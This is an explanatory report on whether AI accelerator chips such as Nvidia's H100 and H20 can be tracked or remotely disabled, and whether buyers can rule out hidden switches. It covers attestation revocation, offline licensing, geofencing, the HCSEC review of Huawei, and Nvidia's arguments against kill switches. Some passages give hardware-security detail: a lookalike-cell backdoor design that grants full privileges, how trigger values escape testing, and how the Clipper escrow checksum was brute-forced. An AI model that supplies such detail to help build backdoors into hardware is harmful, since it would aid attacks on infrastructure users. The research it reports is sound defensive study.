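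Nvidia later released Fleet Intelligence, which is mainly a monitoring service. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the server beside the chips, and it sends readings to a website that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia says the service covered more than 100,000 chips by the end of November 2026. The company will now require some foreign cloud providers to use it.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent reads, including each chip's serial number and unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and the server's name, network addresses and last start-up time. A server's public internet address usually reveals its country without any timing. The agent also reports changing measurements such as clock speed, memory in use and memory errors. An observer could tell from these how busy the ministry's machines were and when they were failing, but not what was in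 a patient's scan.

The service can also check a chip's identity and firmware by attestation. Once a day, or on demand, the chip produces signed measurements of its firmware and settings. Nvidia's servers compare these with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. However, Nvidia offers attestation only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper chips, including the H20, are at the centre of the dispute with China. For these, the service provides no cryptographic proof of identity, only detailed reports from monitoring software that the customer runs.

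Nvidia says the Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data and can't change a chip's settings or operation. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can check this claim. Customers can also run the agent in an offline mode that writes its readings to local files. But the chip's firmware is closed, and Nvidia would have to work through it to stop chips remotely, with or without Fleet Intelligence.

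### Ways of disabling a chip

Methods of disabling a chip vary widely in what they require and in whether an owner can avoid them by disconnecting the chip from the network.

| Method | What the chip needs | On a disconnected machine | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling firmware | A signature check at start-up | No effect until someone installs it | The signature check ships; the disabling firmware is only a proposal |
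| Refused updates | Nothing extra | Same slow effect as on a connected one | Possible today |
| Revoked attestation | A device key and certificates | Little effect if the owner does the checking locally | Ships today |
| Offline licensing in firmware | A signature check, rollback protection and protected memory | Chip stops or slows when its licence runs out | Design on paper |
| Offline licensing in hardware | New circuits throughout the chip | Chip stops when its allowance runs out | Design on paper |
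| Geofencing | A device key, a location check and a locking rule | Depends on how the rule treats silence | Location check exists; the lock is only a proposal |

The most direct method is a firmware update that disables the chip. The chip would accept the update as long as it carried Nvidia's signature. Delivery might take hours at a cloud company that installs updates automatically, but somebody would have to carry the update into an isolated government data centre.

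No public evidence shows that such firmware exists for any Nvidia chip. Wccftech quotes Nvidia's statement that its chips have no feature that would let it, or any "remote actor", disable them. The statement does not cover future firmware.

If an owner refuses updates, the chip keeps its old firmware and becomes outdated, as the first section described. It may also start to fail attestation, which checks that firmware is up to date as well as genuine. If the owner refuses updates for long enough, business partners might stop trusting its machines.

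Nvidia could cause the same loss of trust much faster by revoking a chip's certificates. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes how a computer, called the verifier, checks whether a chip can be trusted. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the chip and three from its driver, and checks with an online Nvidia service whether they are all still valid. It then checks the chip's signature on a report containing 64 measurements and compares those measurements with reference files, also from Nvidia.

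A revoked chip would calculate as fast as before, but other computers would no longer send it confidential data. The ministry could keep using the machines in its own building, because it doesn't need a certificate to trust them. It would have to stop using the machines in the foreign cloud operator's hall for medical work, because it relies on attestation to keep patient records hidden from that operator.

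Revocation serves the legitimate purpose of shutting out chips whose keys have been stolen. Apart from withholding updates, it is the only one of these methods for which everything is already in place. Other companies' services also depend on it. For example, Intel runs a verification service that forwards requests to verify Nvidia chips to Nvidia, though Intel's documentation also describes a local verifier. A site with no internet connection would presumably have to check its chips against old copies of Nvidia's files, so its operators wouldn't learn of a revocation.

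### Licences that run out

Disconnecting a chip from the network doesn't defeat offline licensing, because the chip stops by default unless it has a valid licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that makers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The chip needs three features. The first is the signature check, which stops the owner from installing firmware without the lock. The second is rollback protection, which blocks a return to older firmware. Makers normally include it so that attackers can't bring back a flaw that an update has fixed, but it would also stop the owner from undoing an unwanted update. The third is a small protected memory, which can record the licences the chip has already used. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three.

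The 2024 design came with an estimate that chips with these features could support licensing within a year. More than two years later, no chipmaker seems to have offered such licensing. The engineering may have been harder than estimated, but it is at least as likely that chipmakers were not interested.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that a firmware lock could be vulnerable to a skilled physical attack because it depends on a few critical points. Petrie instead proposes building thousands of tiny locks, called security blocks, into each future chip. Each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data.

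Each block holds an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with every operation the block permits. While the allowance is zero, the block halts its part of the chip. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it, normally through the chip's owner, to the licence issuer, who signs the number and returns it. The block then checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits and raises the allowance if the signature is valid.

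A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy only about 0.5 percent of an H100. But nobody can add circuits to a chip after manufacture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that if a method requires new chips, those chips would take more than a year to make up a large share of the world's supply.

None of this requires the chip to be online. Petrie suggests that in an emergency a courier could carry the random numbers out and the licences back on a storage device. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. At that rate, the ministry's 10,000 chips would need 20 million licences a day. At about 64 bytes per signature, that is roughly 1.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

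The number of trips and how quickly the issuer can disable the chips both depend on how long a licence lasts. If licences last a day, the issuer can stop the ministry's work within a day. If they last three months, the ministry has up to three months to negotiate or find other machines, but a government that wanted to halt a dangerous AI project would have to wait just as long.

A hospital would worry about power cuts, because allowances go back to zero at power-on and every chip would then sit idle until new licences arrived, even if the old ones had weeks to run. The ministry couldn't keep a reserve of licences, since each one must be issued in response to a random number that the block hasn't generated yet. A hospital would also worry about a threat that Petrie lists: if someone destroyed all copies of the issuer's signing key, the chips would never work again. Petrie proposes encrypted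 backups in several places, but the ministry's computing would still depend on a foreign institution continuing to exist and function, as well as on its goodwill.

### Geofencing

Geofencing restricts a chip's use according to its location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would deactivate or limit a chip if it moved to an unauthorised area, and suggests that the same firmware could respond to signs of tampering or unexpected movement. The paper acknowledges that this would only reduce the number of working smuggled chips. IAPS cites printer cartridges as a precedent, since many don't work outside the region where the manufacturer sold them. It also mentions a milder version that would slow the connections between chips until the owner provided an explanation. The chips could still run small jobs but would be much less useful for training a large model.

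Whether a chip keeps working on a disconnected machine depends on what triggers the lock. If the firmware locks the chip only on positive evidence that it is in the wrong place, a smuggler can avoid the lock by disconnecting the machine, which nobody who wanted to stop smuggling would accept. If the chip has to keep proving that it is in the right place, disconnecting the machine locks the chip just as moving it across the border would. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends the second design, with governments requiring always-on tracking so that new chips "must securely attest to their location in order to function".

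Judging by the published work, the locking part of geofencing is still an idea. Ansari considers software location checks feasible in the near term but thinks hardware versions with strong tamper protection need more research. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement mechanisms in general are still largely policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build. It argues for hardware that can slow a chip by degrees, because a full-chip kill switch would also halt every other job sharing the chip.

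### From a location check to a kill switch

A chip keeps working whatever the result of a location check, whereas a kill switch inside the chip makes its operation depend on outside permission. Transformer is right that delay-based tracking needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. To turn a location check into a kill switch, the chip's maker would have to add a rule that ties the chip's operation to the result of the check, and a way to stop the owner from removing that rule.

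Locating a chip and disabling it can both rely on the same device key. A landmark server needs the key to know which chip has answered, and a licence issuer can use it to grant permission to one chip and deny it to another. Without individual keys, a foreign party could only threaten to disable all of its customers' chips at once, a threat that would not be very credible because carrying it out would be commercially ruinous. With them, it could disable one ministry's 10,000 chips and leave a neighbouring country's running.

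Location checks and remote locks can also reach a chip by the same route. Avellar and Grunewald's plan for location checks begins with a firmware update from the chip's maker, and a later update with an equally valid signature could add a lock. A buyer who has accepted the first update has no technical way to accept only that one, particularly if rollback protection prevents a return to the earlier firmware.

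Data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, and the undated *Location Verification for AI Chips* acknowledges that owners would have to reconfigure their networks to let the landmarks' messages through. To prove that it hadn't moved its chips, a ministry that now keeps them off the internet would have to open a connection from time to time, giving up part of its best protection against a remote command.

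The H100 has two of these three components, a device key and the ability to accept signed firmware, with or without location checks. A buyer who defeated every proposal for such checks would still depend on Nvidia not to write a disabling update. A mandatory check would mainly add the channel and regular contact. On purely technical grounds, China's regulators therefore had more reason to worry about who signs the firmware than about tracking.

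The suspicion that tracking leads to shutdown has a better basis in what advocates of tracking have written. IAPS presents its checks as a way for owners to make claims about their chips and denies that they would allow invasive monitoring, but it says in the same document that regulators might later lock down or throttle chips in restricted locations. The undated proposal suggests throttling or deactivating chips that fail repeated checks, though only after thorough testing, and *The Closing Window* would build tracking and shutdown together from the start. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, design their methods to detect violations and leave the response to investigators. None of these advocates speaks for Nvidia or the US government, but officials in Beijing or elsewhere can read in their papers how shutdown could follow tracking.

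If the 2024 estimate is roughly right, a willing maker could add firmware licensing in about a year to chips like the H100 that customers already own. The decision would rest with the company that holds the signing key and the government that regulates it, and foreign buyers have no say in either.

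## Can a buyer prove that a chip has no hidden switch?

A buyer can prove that a chip has a hidden switch by finding it and setting it off, but to prove that there is none, the buyer would have to rule out every place where a switch could sit and every signal that could trigger it. No chipmaker, however honest, can currently supply the "convincing security proofs" demanded of Nvidia in the Chinese commentary of August 2025.

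The H100's 80 billion transistors leave plenty of room for a hidden circuit, outsiders can't read its firmware, and a dormant switch doesn't have to affect the chip's normal operation. *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2019), makes the same point about Huawei's 5G equipment and computer hardware in general, arguing that buyers must trust their suppliers completely although "it's impossible to verify that they're trustworthy". Buyers can still gather evidence, and some kinds are much better than others.

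### Testing and monitoring

In functional testing, the buyer feeds a chip known inputs and checks the outputs. This catches faults that show up in ordinary use, but a well-designed switch would respond only to a secret value. If the health ministry's 10,000 chips could each try a billion values a second, they would get through every possible 64-bit trigger in about three weeks. Trying every 128-bit trigger would take them about a billion billion years, and a circuit that recognises one needs only a few thousand transistors.

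Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend functional testing as a cheap routine check, but warn that a rare enough trigger will escape any realistic test. (A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits.) A switch could also work on a timer. Testers can set a server's clock forward, but this won't affect a circuit that counts the chip's own hours of operation.

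Testers can also measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, since extra circuits draw a little extra power. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the smallest circuit this approach can detect at 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 the size of the whole design. For an H100, the smallest detectable circuit would have about 8 million transistors. One of the security blocks that Petrie proposes for offline licensing has about 40,000, far too few to detect this way. The paper also considers building detection circuits into the chip, but a dishonest factory could alter those too.

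Traffic monitoring is better at detecting spying than kill switches. A chip that reports its location or leaks patient records has to send data out, and a ministry that records all traffic leaving its data centre has a fair chance of noticing, even if it can't decrypt the message. A kill switch only has to receive a signal, so there may be no unusual traffic until somebody uses it, and the trigger could arrive inside an ordinary file.

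### Looking at the circuits

A chip's logic consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors that each do one simple operation. An attacker can hide a function by adding cells in unused space or replacing existing ones. An inspector looks for such changes by grinding and etching away the silicon from the back of the chip, photographing the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and comparing the pictures with the design files.

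This destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only samples. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact have so far needed a particle accelerator to produce sharp enough images, and infrared images are too coarse.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of inspection on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres to the more modern 28. One team made ten changes per chip at random positions, adding four cells and replacing six. It changed the design files rather than the silicon, so that a genuine chip would appear to have been tampered with. A second team then had to find the 40 differences among 3.4 million cells.

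The inspection found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell, and raised 517 false alarms. Dust and debris on the samples caused 161 of the false alarms. The three missed changes were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the software ran for another two to five.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures with a method that compares the positions of the small metal contacts in each cell. The method found all 24 replaced cells, though on one chip it misidentified thousands of bright spots in the images as contacts.

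| Chip | Cells | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

These detection rates apply to changes made at random, but a capable attacker would choose changes that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues searched for pairs of cells that do different jobs but have identical contact patterns. They found one pair on the 90-nanometre chip, one on the 40-nanometre chip and five on the 28-nanometre chip. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that inverts it.

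They then used such lookalikes to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, gave every program the highest level of access. They never manufactured the altered design. The backdoor would also be exposed as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A version that stayed dormant until secretly triggered would need many more swaps, which would give an inspector more to find.

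Designers can avoid this particular weakness by barring the lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues did this in the 28-nanometre design, its area grew by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. But a buyer can only ask the chip's designer to do it.

AI chips are harder to inspect than any of the four test chips. The H100 is made with a much finer process than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as they shrink. The 2023 team took about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that pace, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an H100, which measures roughly 800 square millimetres, and its smaller features would need higher magnification. A government could buy more microscopes, but it would also need people to examine the false alarms, about 62,000 for every billion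 cells at the 2026 rate for the 28-nanometre chip.

The number of chips the ministry would have to destroy is a smaller obstacle. A foreign party that wanted to halt the ministry's work would need the switch in a large share of the ministry's chips. If half of them had it, a random sample of five would include at least one with the switch 97 percent of the time. A party that wanted to spy might alter only 1 percent. The ministry would then need to destroy about 300 chips, which would cost more than $10 million at $35,000 each, for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one.

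### What the comparison assumes

All these inspections compare the chip with its design, so the inspector needs a design that is known to be clean. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout has no backdoor and that the danger comes from the factory or transport. Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption and explicitly set aside dishonest employees at the design company.

That would suit Nvidia if it wanted to check TSMC's work. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* shows why it might. The paper describes a contest in which four teams with 23 chip designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

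A foreign government that distrusts Nvidia can't rule out a hidden switch by comparing a chip with its design files. If Nvidia had put a switch in the H20, the switch would be in those files, and even a perfect inspection would find that the chip matched them. The buyer would have to study the design and work out what each part is for. That requires the maker's cooperation, unless the maker has published the design, as some proposals for shared switches envisage. Even then, a disabling function could rely on parts that have an innocent purpose, such as the circuits that check firmware signatures.

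### Britain's examination of Huawei

Firmware is easier to study than circuits if the maker hands over the source code. Britain has tried this for longer, and more openly, than perhaps any other country. Under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010 to examine the equipment it sold to British telephone companies.

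Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products mattered and sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level required of intelligence officers. An oversight board with members from government, industry and Huawei reported every year, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei.

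According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the telephone companies, including default passwords and memory errors that outsiders could exploit. An attacker who knew of these flaws and could reach the equipment might read users' traffic or disable parts of the network.

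The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from Chinese state interference. But even an accidental flaw can serve as a kill switch, because a maker that knows it is unrepaired can use it to stop the equipment and later call it a mistake. Inspectors who find the flaw can have it fixed, but they usually can't tell from the code whether somebody left it there on purpose.

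Telephone equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable programs that a company builds from its source code. The centre's most serious difficulty was that it could read the source code Huawei had supplied but could not confirm that Huawei had used it to build the binaries running in British networks. A binary might have contained a backdoor that did not appear in the source code the centre reviewed.

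To check that the source code it has inspected is the code in the product, a buyer can build the program again from the source and test whether the result is equivalent to what the maker ships. Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) tried this with four products. It succeeded with a piece of broadband equipment, but no British company could deploy that version because it didn't fit with the rest of their systems. The centre could not reliably repeat Huawei's build process because it was disorderly, with old tools and leftovers from earlier builds on the machines. The HCSEC Oversight Board also noted that a match would prove only that the centre had read the right code, not that the code was safe.

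In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board judged that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 it offered "only limited assurance". The board became less confident because the centre had learned more about how Huawei made its software, though Huawei's equipment had not necessarily become worse.

The process brought improvements. By the end of 2020, Huawei had provided matching source code for eight product builds and fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). But the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality that year.

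The 2021 report also shows how much such a centre depends on others. Huawei delivered hardware late for six of nine requests, though the board found that this did no harm. American sanctions were a bigger problem because they weakened Britain's ability to check Chinese equipment. After Washington tightened its rules on Huawei in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products, and advised telephone companies to stop buying them.

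A similar centre for AI chips would have fewer products to examine, and Nvidia's build process may well be tidier than Huawei's was. But the centre would need the source code for the firmware and drivers, a way to match that code to the shipped binaries, and continued cooperation from Nvidia, which guards its designs closely. Attestation can't replace this work, because it identifies a chip's firmware without showing what that firmware does.

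### Updates after a clean inspection

Even if the ministry gets all of this and its reviewers find no switch, their finding applies only to the firmware version they reviewed. Nvidia could sign a new version that disables the chips the following month. That version could use circuits the chips already have, so even a complete physical inspection would not have revealed anything wrong.

The ministry could refuse all further updates, which would keep the inspection current but leave security holes open. It could install updates as they arrive and accept that the inspection is out of date. Or it could have reviewers examine each update first. The British centre aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, which would be far too slow for updates that fix urgent flaws. If the maker supplied source code and a repeatable build with every release, reviewers could concentrate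 on the lines that had changed, and better software tools would shorten the work further. Even then, a known hole would stay open during each review unless the ministry installed the update unchecked.

### Isolating the machines

A buyer who can't prove that a chip has no hidden switch can still make one harder to use. The strictest way is to keep the machines in a data centre with no connection to outside networks, and to check all data and software before carrying them in by hand.

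Isolation blocks commands sent over the internet and stops the chips from reporting their location or leaking data over a network. The ministry's own staff would install every update, so they could test each one on a few machines for some weeks before installing it on the rest. That would catch a version that disables chips immediately, but not one that waits for a date or a trigger.

Isolation leaves several gaps. An internal timer, like an expiring licence, needs no message from outside. An employee could carry a trigger in, knowingly or not. The trigger could also be hidden in the data the chips process, such as a hospital scan, since a 128-bit trigger takes up only 16 bytes. This would be difficult, because software converts the scan into other numbers before the chip works on it, and the attacker would have to predict those numbers. Isolation also doesn't help if repairs are refused.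 The ministry can't isolate the chips in the foreign operator's hall, because it reaches them over a network and doesn't control the building.

The drawbacks of isolating the machines depend mostly on what they are used for. Training a model on stored patient records requires few outside connections, so the ministry would mainly have to pay for extra staff and accept slower repairs, because the maker's engineers could not log in to diagnose faults. Reading new scans for hundreds of hospitals requires a constant flow of data. The ministry could build a private network for this, but each hospital on it would give an attacker another way in. A company that serves the public over the internet can't isolate its machines this way.

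Such a company can still restrict which machines communicate with each other. It might put its AI chips on an internal network and let only ordinary servers, ideally from another supplier, exchange messages with the outside. Britain's telephone companies did something similar, and the NCSC judged that the design of most of their networks limited attackers' access to Huawei equipment and made its flaws harder to exploit. Restricting connections is weaker than full isolation, but it can protect against accidental flaws as well as deliberate switches, and the buyer can do it without the maker's help.

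### Denials, audits and inspections as evidence

A clean result tells a buyer something only if a chip with a hidden switch would have been likely to fail. Suppose the ministry starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance that its chips have one. If an inspection would find a real switch 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If it would find one only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 7 percent. (These figures are only for illustration, because nobody has measured such a rate for an AI chip.)

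By this standard a supplier's denial is worth very little, because a company that had installed a secret switch would deny it too. Even an honest denial covers only what the company knows, and does not rule out tampering at the factory or a future government order. A denial gains some weight if the company puts it in a contract with heavy penalties, since a lie would then be expensive. In November 2026, Kahan (2026) reported in *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, on the Israeli news site Ynet, an American congressman's account that Nvidia representatives had privately admitted that the company could track its chips, contrary to its public position. This is one person's account, and tracking a chip is very different from shutting it down remotely. If the account is accurate, though, buyers have reason to read Nvidia's other assurances more carefully.

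An audit like Britain's is considerably more useful. It gave the NCSC enough knowledge of Huawei's equipment to direct repairs in an emergency. Such an audit is good at finding carelessness but provides much weaker evidence about intent. The NCSC believed that the defects were not the work of the Chinese state, but this view covered only the defects the centre had found, in code that it could not match to the products in use.

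The value of a physical inspection depends on whom the buyer suspects. On older chips, it provides good evidence that no one tampered carelessly with the chip at the factory, but rather weaker evidence that no expert did. If the buyer suspects the chip's designer, or a government that can give the designer orders, comparing the chip with the designer's own files provides almost no evidence that the chip is free of a hidden switch.

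Chinese laboratories have had access to the H20 since 2024, and China's government has apparently never publicised a working switch, although it had strong reason to. This silence is only weak evidence that the chip has no switch, because a laboratory might keep such a discovery secret to study or exploit it, and a dormant switch could have escaped the search. It is still better evidence than Nvidia's denial, because it comes from people who wanted to find a switch.

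## Why does Nvidia reject kill switches, and has its position held?

Nvidia made its fullest case against kill switches in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, published in English and Chinese on 5 August 2025, five days after the CAC's summons. Chinese officials suspected that Nvidia had already built such switches, and some American politicians wanted it to. In May, Representative Bill Foster described plans for a bill that would make regulators track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that, on the day of Reber's post, a senior American official discussed possible software or physical changes to help locate chips.

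Reber therefore had to assure Beijing that the chips contained no kill switch while persuading Washington never to require one. The assurance is weak evidence, as any supplier's denial would be, but the argument to Washington can be judged on its merits.

### Reber's argument

Reber first argues that a kill switch might stop CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, since Nvidia makes processors for these as well as for AI companies. This exaggerates the reach of the American proposals, which mainly concerned powerful data-centre chips, not the processor inside a scanner. But the health ministry's 10,000 chips are data-centre chips, and hospitals would be in trouble if they all stopped.

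Reber then objects that a built-in switch is a single point of failure. Security engineers prefer several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still has to defeat the next. If a switch obeys a single key, whoever holds that key can bypass all the other layers.

That is true, but Nvidia's chips already have such a weakness, because a thief with Nvidia's signing key could write firmware that disables them. A kill switch would make the attack easier, because the disabling code would already be on every chip and the thief would only have to send a command.

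With offline licensing, someone who copied the issuer's key could issue extra licences but couldn't cancel existing ones, so the ministry's chips would keep running. The theft would mainly hurt a government relying on the switch to stop smuggled chips or a dangerous AI project. To halt the ministry's work, an attacker would have to destroy the key or prevent the issuer from using it.

Reber also expects hackers and hostile states to exploit any built-in switch, and contrasts such switches with the industry's response to Spectre and Meltdown. Researchers disclosed these two processor flaws in January 2018, and companies and governments rushed to fix them. The flaws show that good designers can miss a serious mistake in a widely used chip for many years, and a mistake in the part that can shut the chip down would be especially dangerous. Because both flaws were accidents, they are weak evidence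 of how often attackers take over deliberate controls.

A Greek telephone scandal supports Reber better than his own example does, because it shows that intruders can exploit a disclosed control that nobody uses. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including the prime minister's, by secretly activating a wiretapping function that the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson had included in its exchanges for police use. The function was known in the industry, and Vodafone had not bought the software needed to use it lawfully.

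Nvidia's next claim is that kill switches would damage trust in American technology. Even a switch that no hacker could breach would let a foreign party stop the ministry's machines. China's reaction in July 2025 supports the claim, since the CAC's complaint drew on a tracking bill that Congress had not passed. DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would make the US government appear to control more of the country's AI technology, although companies have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are.

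Six companies told congressional leaders the opposite. Their letter, described in NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, predicted that better verification would bring more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets. The two sides may have different customers in mind. A Malaysian data centre that needs an American export licence might welcome a check that clears it of suspicion, while a Chinese ministry has nothing to gain from revealing its chips' location to an American government it fears. An off switch is harder to sell to either buyer because it offers no comparable benefit, unless accepting it is the only way to get the chips.

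Reber's post argues that people accept "find my phone" and remote wiping because these are optional software features that the user controls, whereas a hard-wired kill switch is permanent and beyond the user's control. Reber compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Some American car lenders similarly fit financed cars with a device that prevents the engine from starting after a missed payment. Borrowers agree to this in the contract, often because they couldn't otherwise get a loan, and some have been stranded. So people do buy machines with a disclosed kill switch when they have few alternatives, and most countries that want advanced AI chips have few alternatives too.

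For a buyer, Reber's distinction between software and hardware matters less than who can use the control and whether the buyer can remove it. Firmware is software, but the owner of an H100 can't replace it, so the ministry would have no more control over a lock in the firmware than over one in the circuits. A hardware switch would pose no threat if only the ministry could operate it.

### Secret backdoors and disclosed switches

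Reber's case is strongest against secret backdoors. But the published American proposals, such as CNAS's operating licences, mostly describe disclosed controls, so his complaint about controls that work without the user's knowledge doesn't apply to them. Outside experts could also test a disclosed design before anyone relied on it.

The dangers of stolen keys and design mistakes remain. The first can be reduced by dividing control between two institutions, so that a thief would have to rob both. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if the ministry's licences need both signatures, either institution can stop the chips by failing to sign. If each has a 1 percent chance of such a failure, the ministry's risk of a halt is about 2 percent, twice what it would be with one issuer.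 (The percentages are only for illustration.)

Distrust is harder to reduce through design, because the buyer may fully understand the mechanism and still not trust the people who control it.

Reber therefore gives good reasons to reject a secret switch and to be wary of a disclosed one. He goes further and says that hard-coded, single-point controls are "always a bad idea". To show that, he would have to compare the risks of a switch with the harm it might prevent, but he mentions that harm only in passing, as "the risk of misuse". A government that thought AI might cause a catastrophe could accept all his technical points and still want a switch.

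### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, designed it to encrypt telephone calls strongly while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Third parties held copies of the encryption keys, an arrangement called key escrow.

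Each chip had an identification number and its own secret key, called the unit key. The government split a copy of the unit key into two parts, neither of which was useful alone. The standards agency NIST held one part, and an office of the Treasury Department held the other.

The two phones on a call also agreed on a temporary session key, which encrypted the conversation. Before the conversation began, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained:

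- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with the unit key
- the chip's 32-bit identification number
- a 16-bit checksum, a short value that the receiving chip used to check that the field was valid

The chip then encrypted the whole field with another key, which all Clipper chips shared. An investigator who had recorded a call would use the shared key to read the identification number, then ask the two agencies for their parts of that chip's unit key. The combined parts would decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the call. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the checksum was correct, to stop users from leaving the field out.

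In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. Blaze estimated that this would take about 42 minutes on average with a prototype card that used the same system. That was too slow for most phone calls but practical for messages that weren't urgent. The other person's chip would accept the false field, but an investigator would find nothing useful in it.

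Nvidia's post refers to flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, but Blaze's discovery let users keep the strong encryption while escaping the government's access. It did not let strangers listen to anyone's calls. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an owner forging a licence to keep running a chip that the issuer wants to stop. This would worry the government relying on the switch much more than it would worry a hospital.

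The flaw was also easy to avoid with a longer checksum. At the speed of Blaze's test, guessing a 64-bit one would take more than 20 billion years. Still, some of the world's best cryptographers had let a short checksum through. That supports Reber's general point about design mistakes more than his description of this one.

The Clipper chip failed commercially. AT&T put it in a phone encryption device, but the US Justice Department was the only significant buyer, and by 1996 the chip no longer mattered. Users could get encryption software without escrow, some of it free, and the NSA kept Clipper's encryption method secret, so outside experts could not examine it fully. The administration was willing to allow exports of Clipper products, but a foreign company that bought one would have given the American government a way to listen to its calls.

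Clipper's failure is good evidence for Reber's claim about trust. It is less useful for predicting how buyers would respond to AI chips with kill switches, because Clipper's customers had alternatives and the government never forced them to buy it. A country that needs thousands of advanced AI chips has far fewer alternatives, although a kill switch would encourage it to look for them.

Clipper also differed in that it protected the secrecy of phone calls. If a thief had stolen the escrowed keys, the phones' owners might never have known, and nobody could have made the recorded calls secret again. If the ministry's chips stopped, it would notice at once and the issuer could usually restart them, but a patient might die in the meantime.

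### From an optional tool to a required one

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its products after selling them. Independent experts interviewed for the report agreed with Foster that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them. Google was already tracking its own AI chips and others in its data centres, according to two people with knowledge of its operations.

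In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that could do some of this. It described the tool, which became Fleet Intelligence, as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data-centre operators find overheating machines and failing parts. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the announcement. It repeated that its chips had no kill switches, no backdoors and no "hardware tracking technology", which does not rule out tracking by software.

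*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report in The Standard, noted that the tool's location check could also answer calls from the White House and Congress for measures against smuggling. The report cited software experts who thought Nvidia could check locations without weakening the chips' security.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026). The association also joined CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, and other trade groups in a letter asking lawmakers to evaluate the proposals with experts at NIST and in the industry before requiring anything.

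Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in November, telling MIT Technology Review that company representatives had privately said they could implement the bill's tracking measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes his summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

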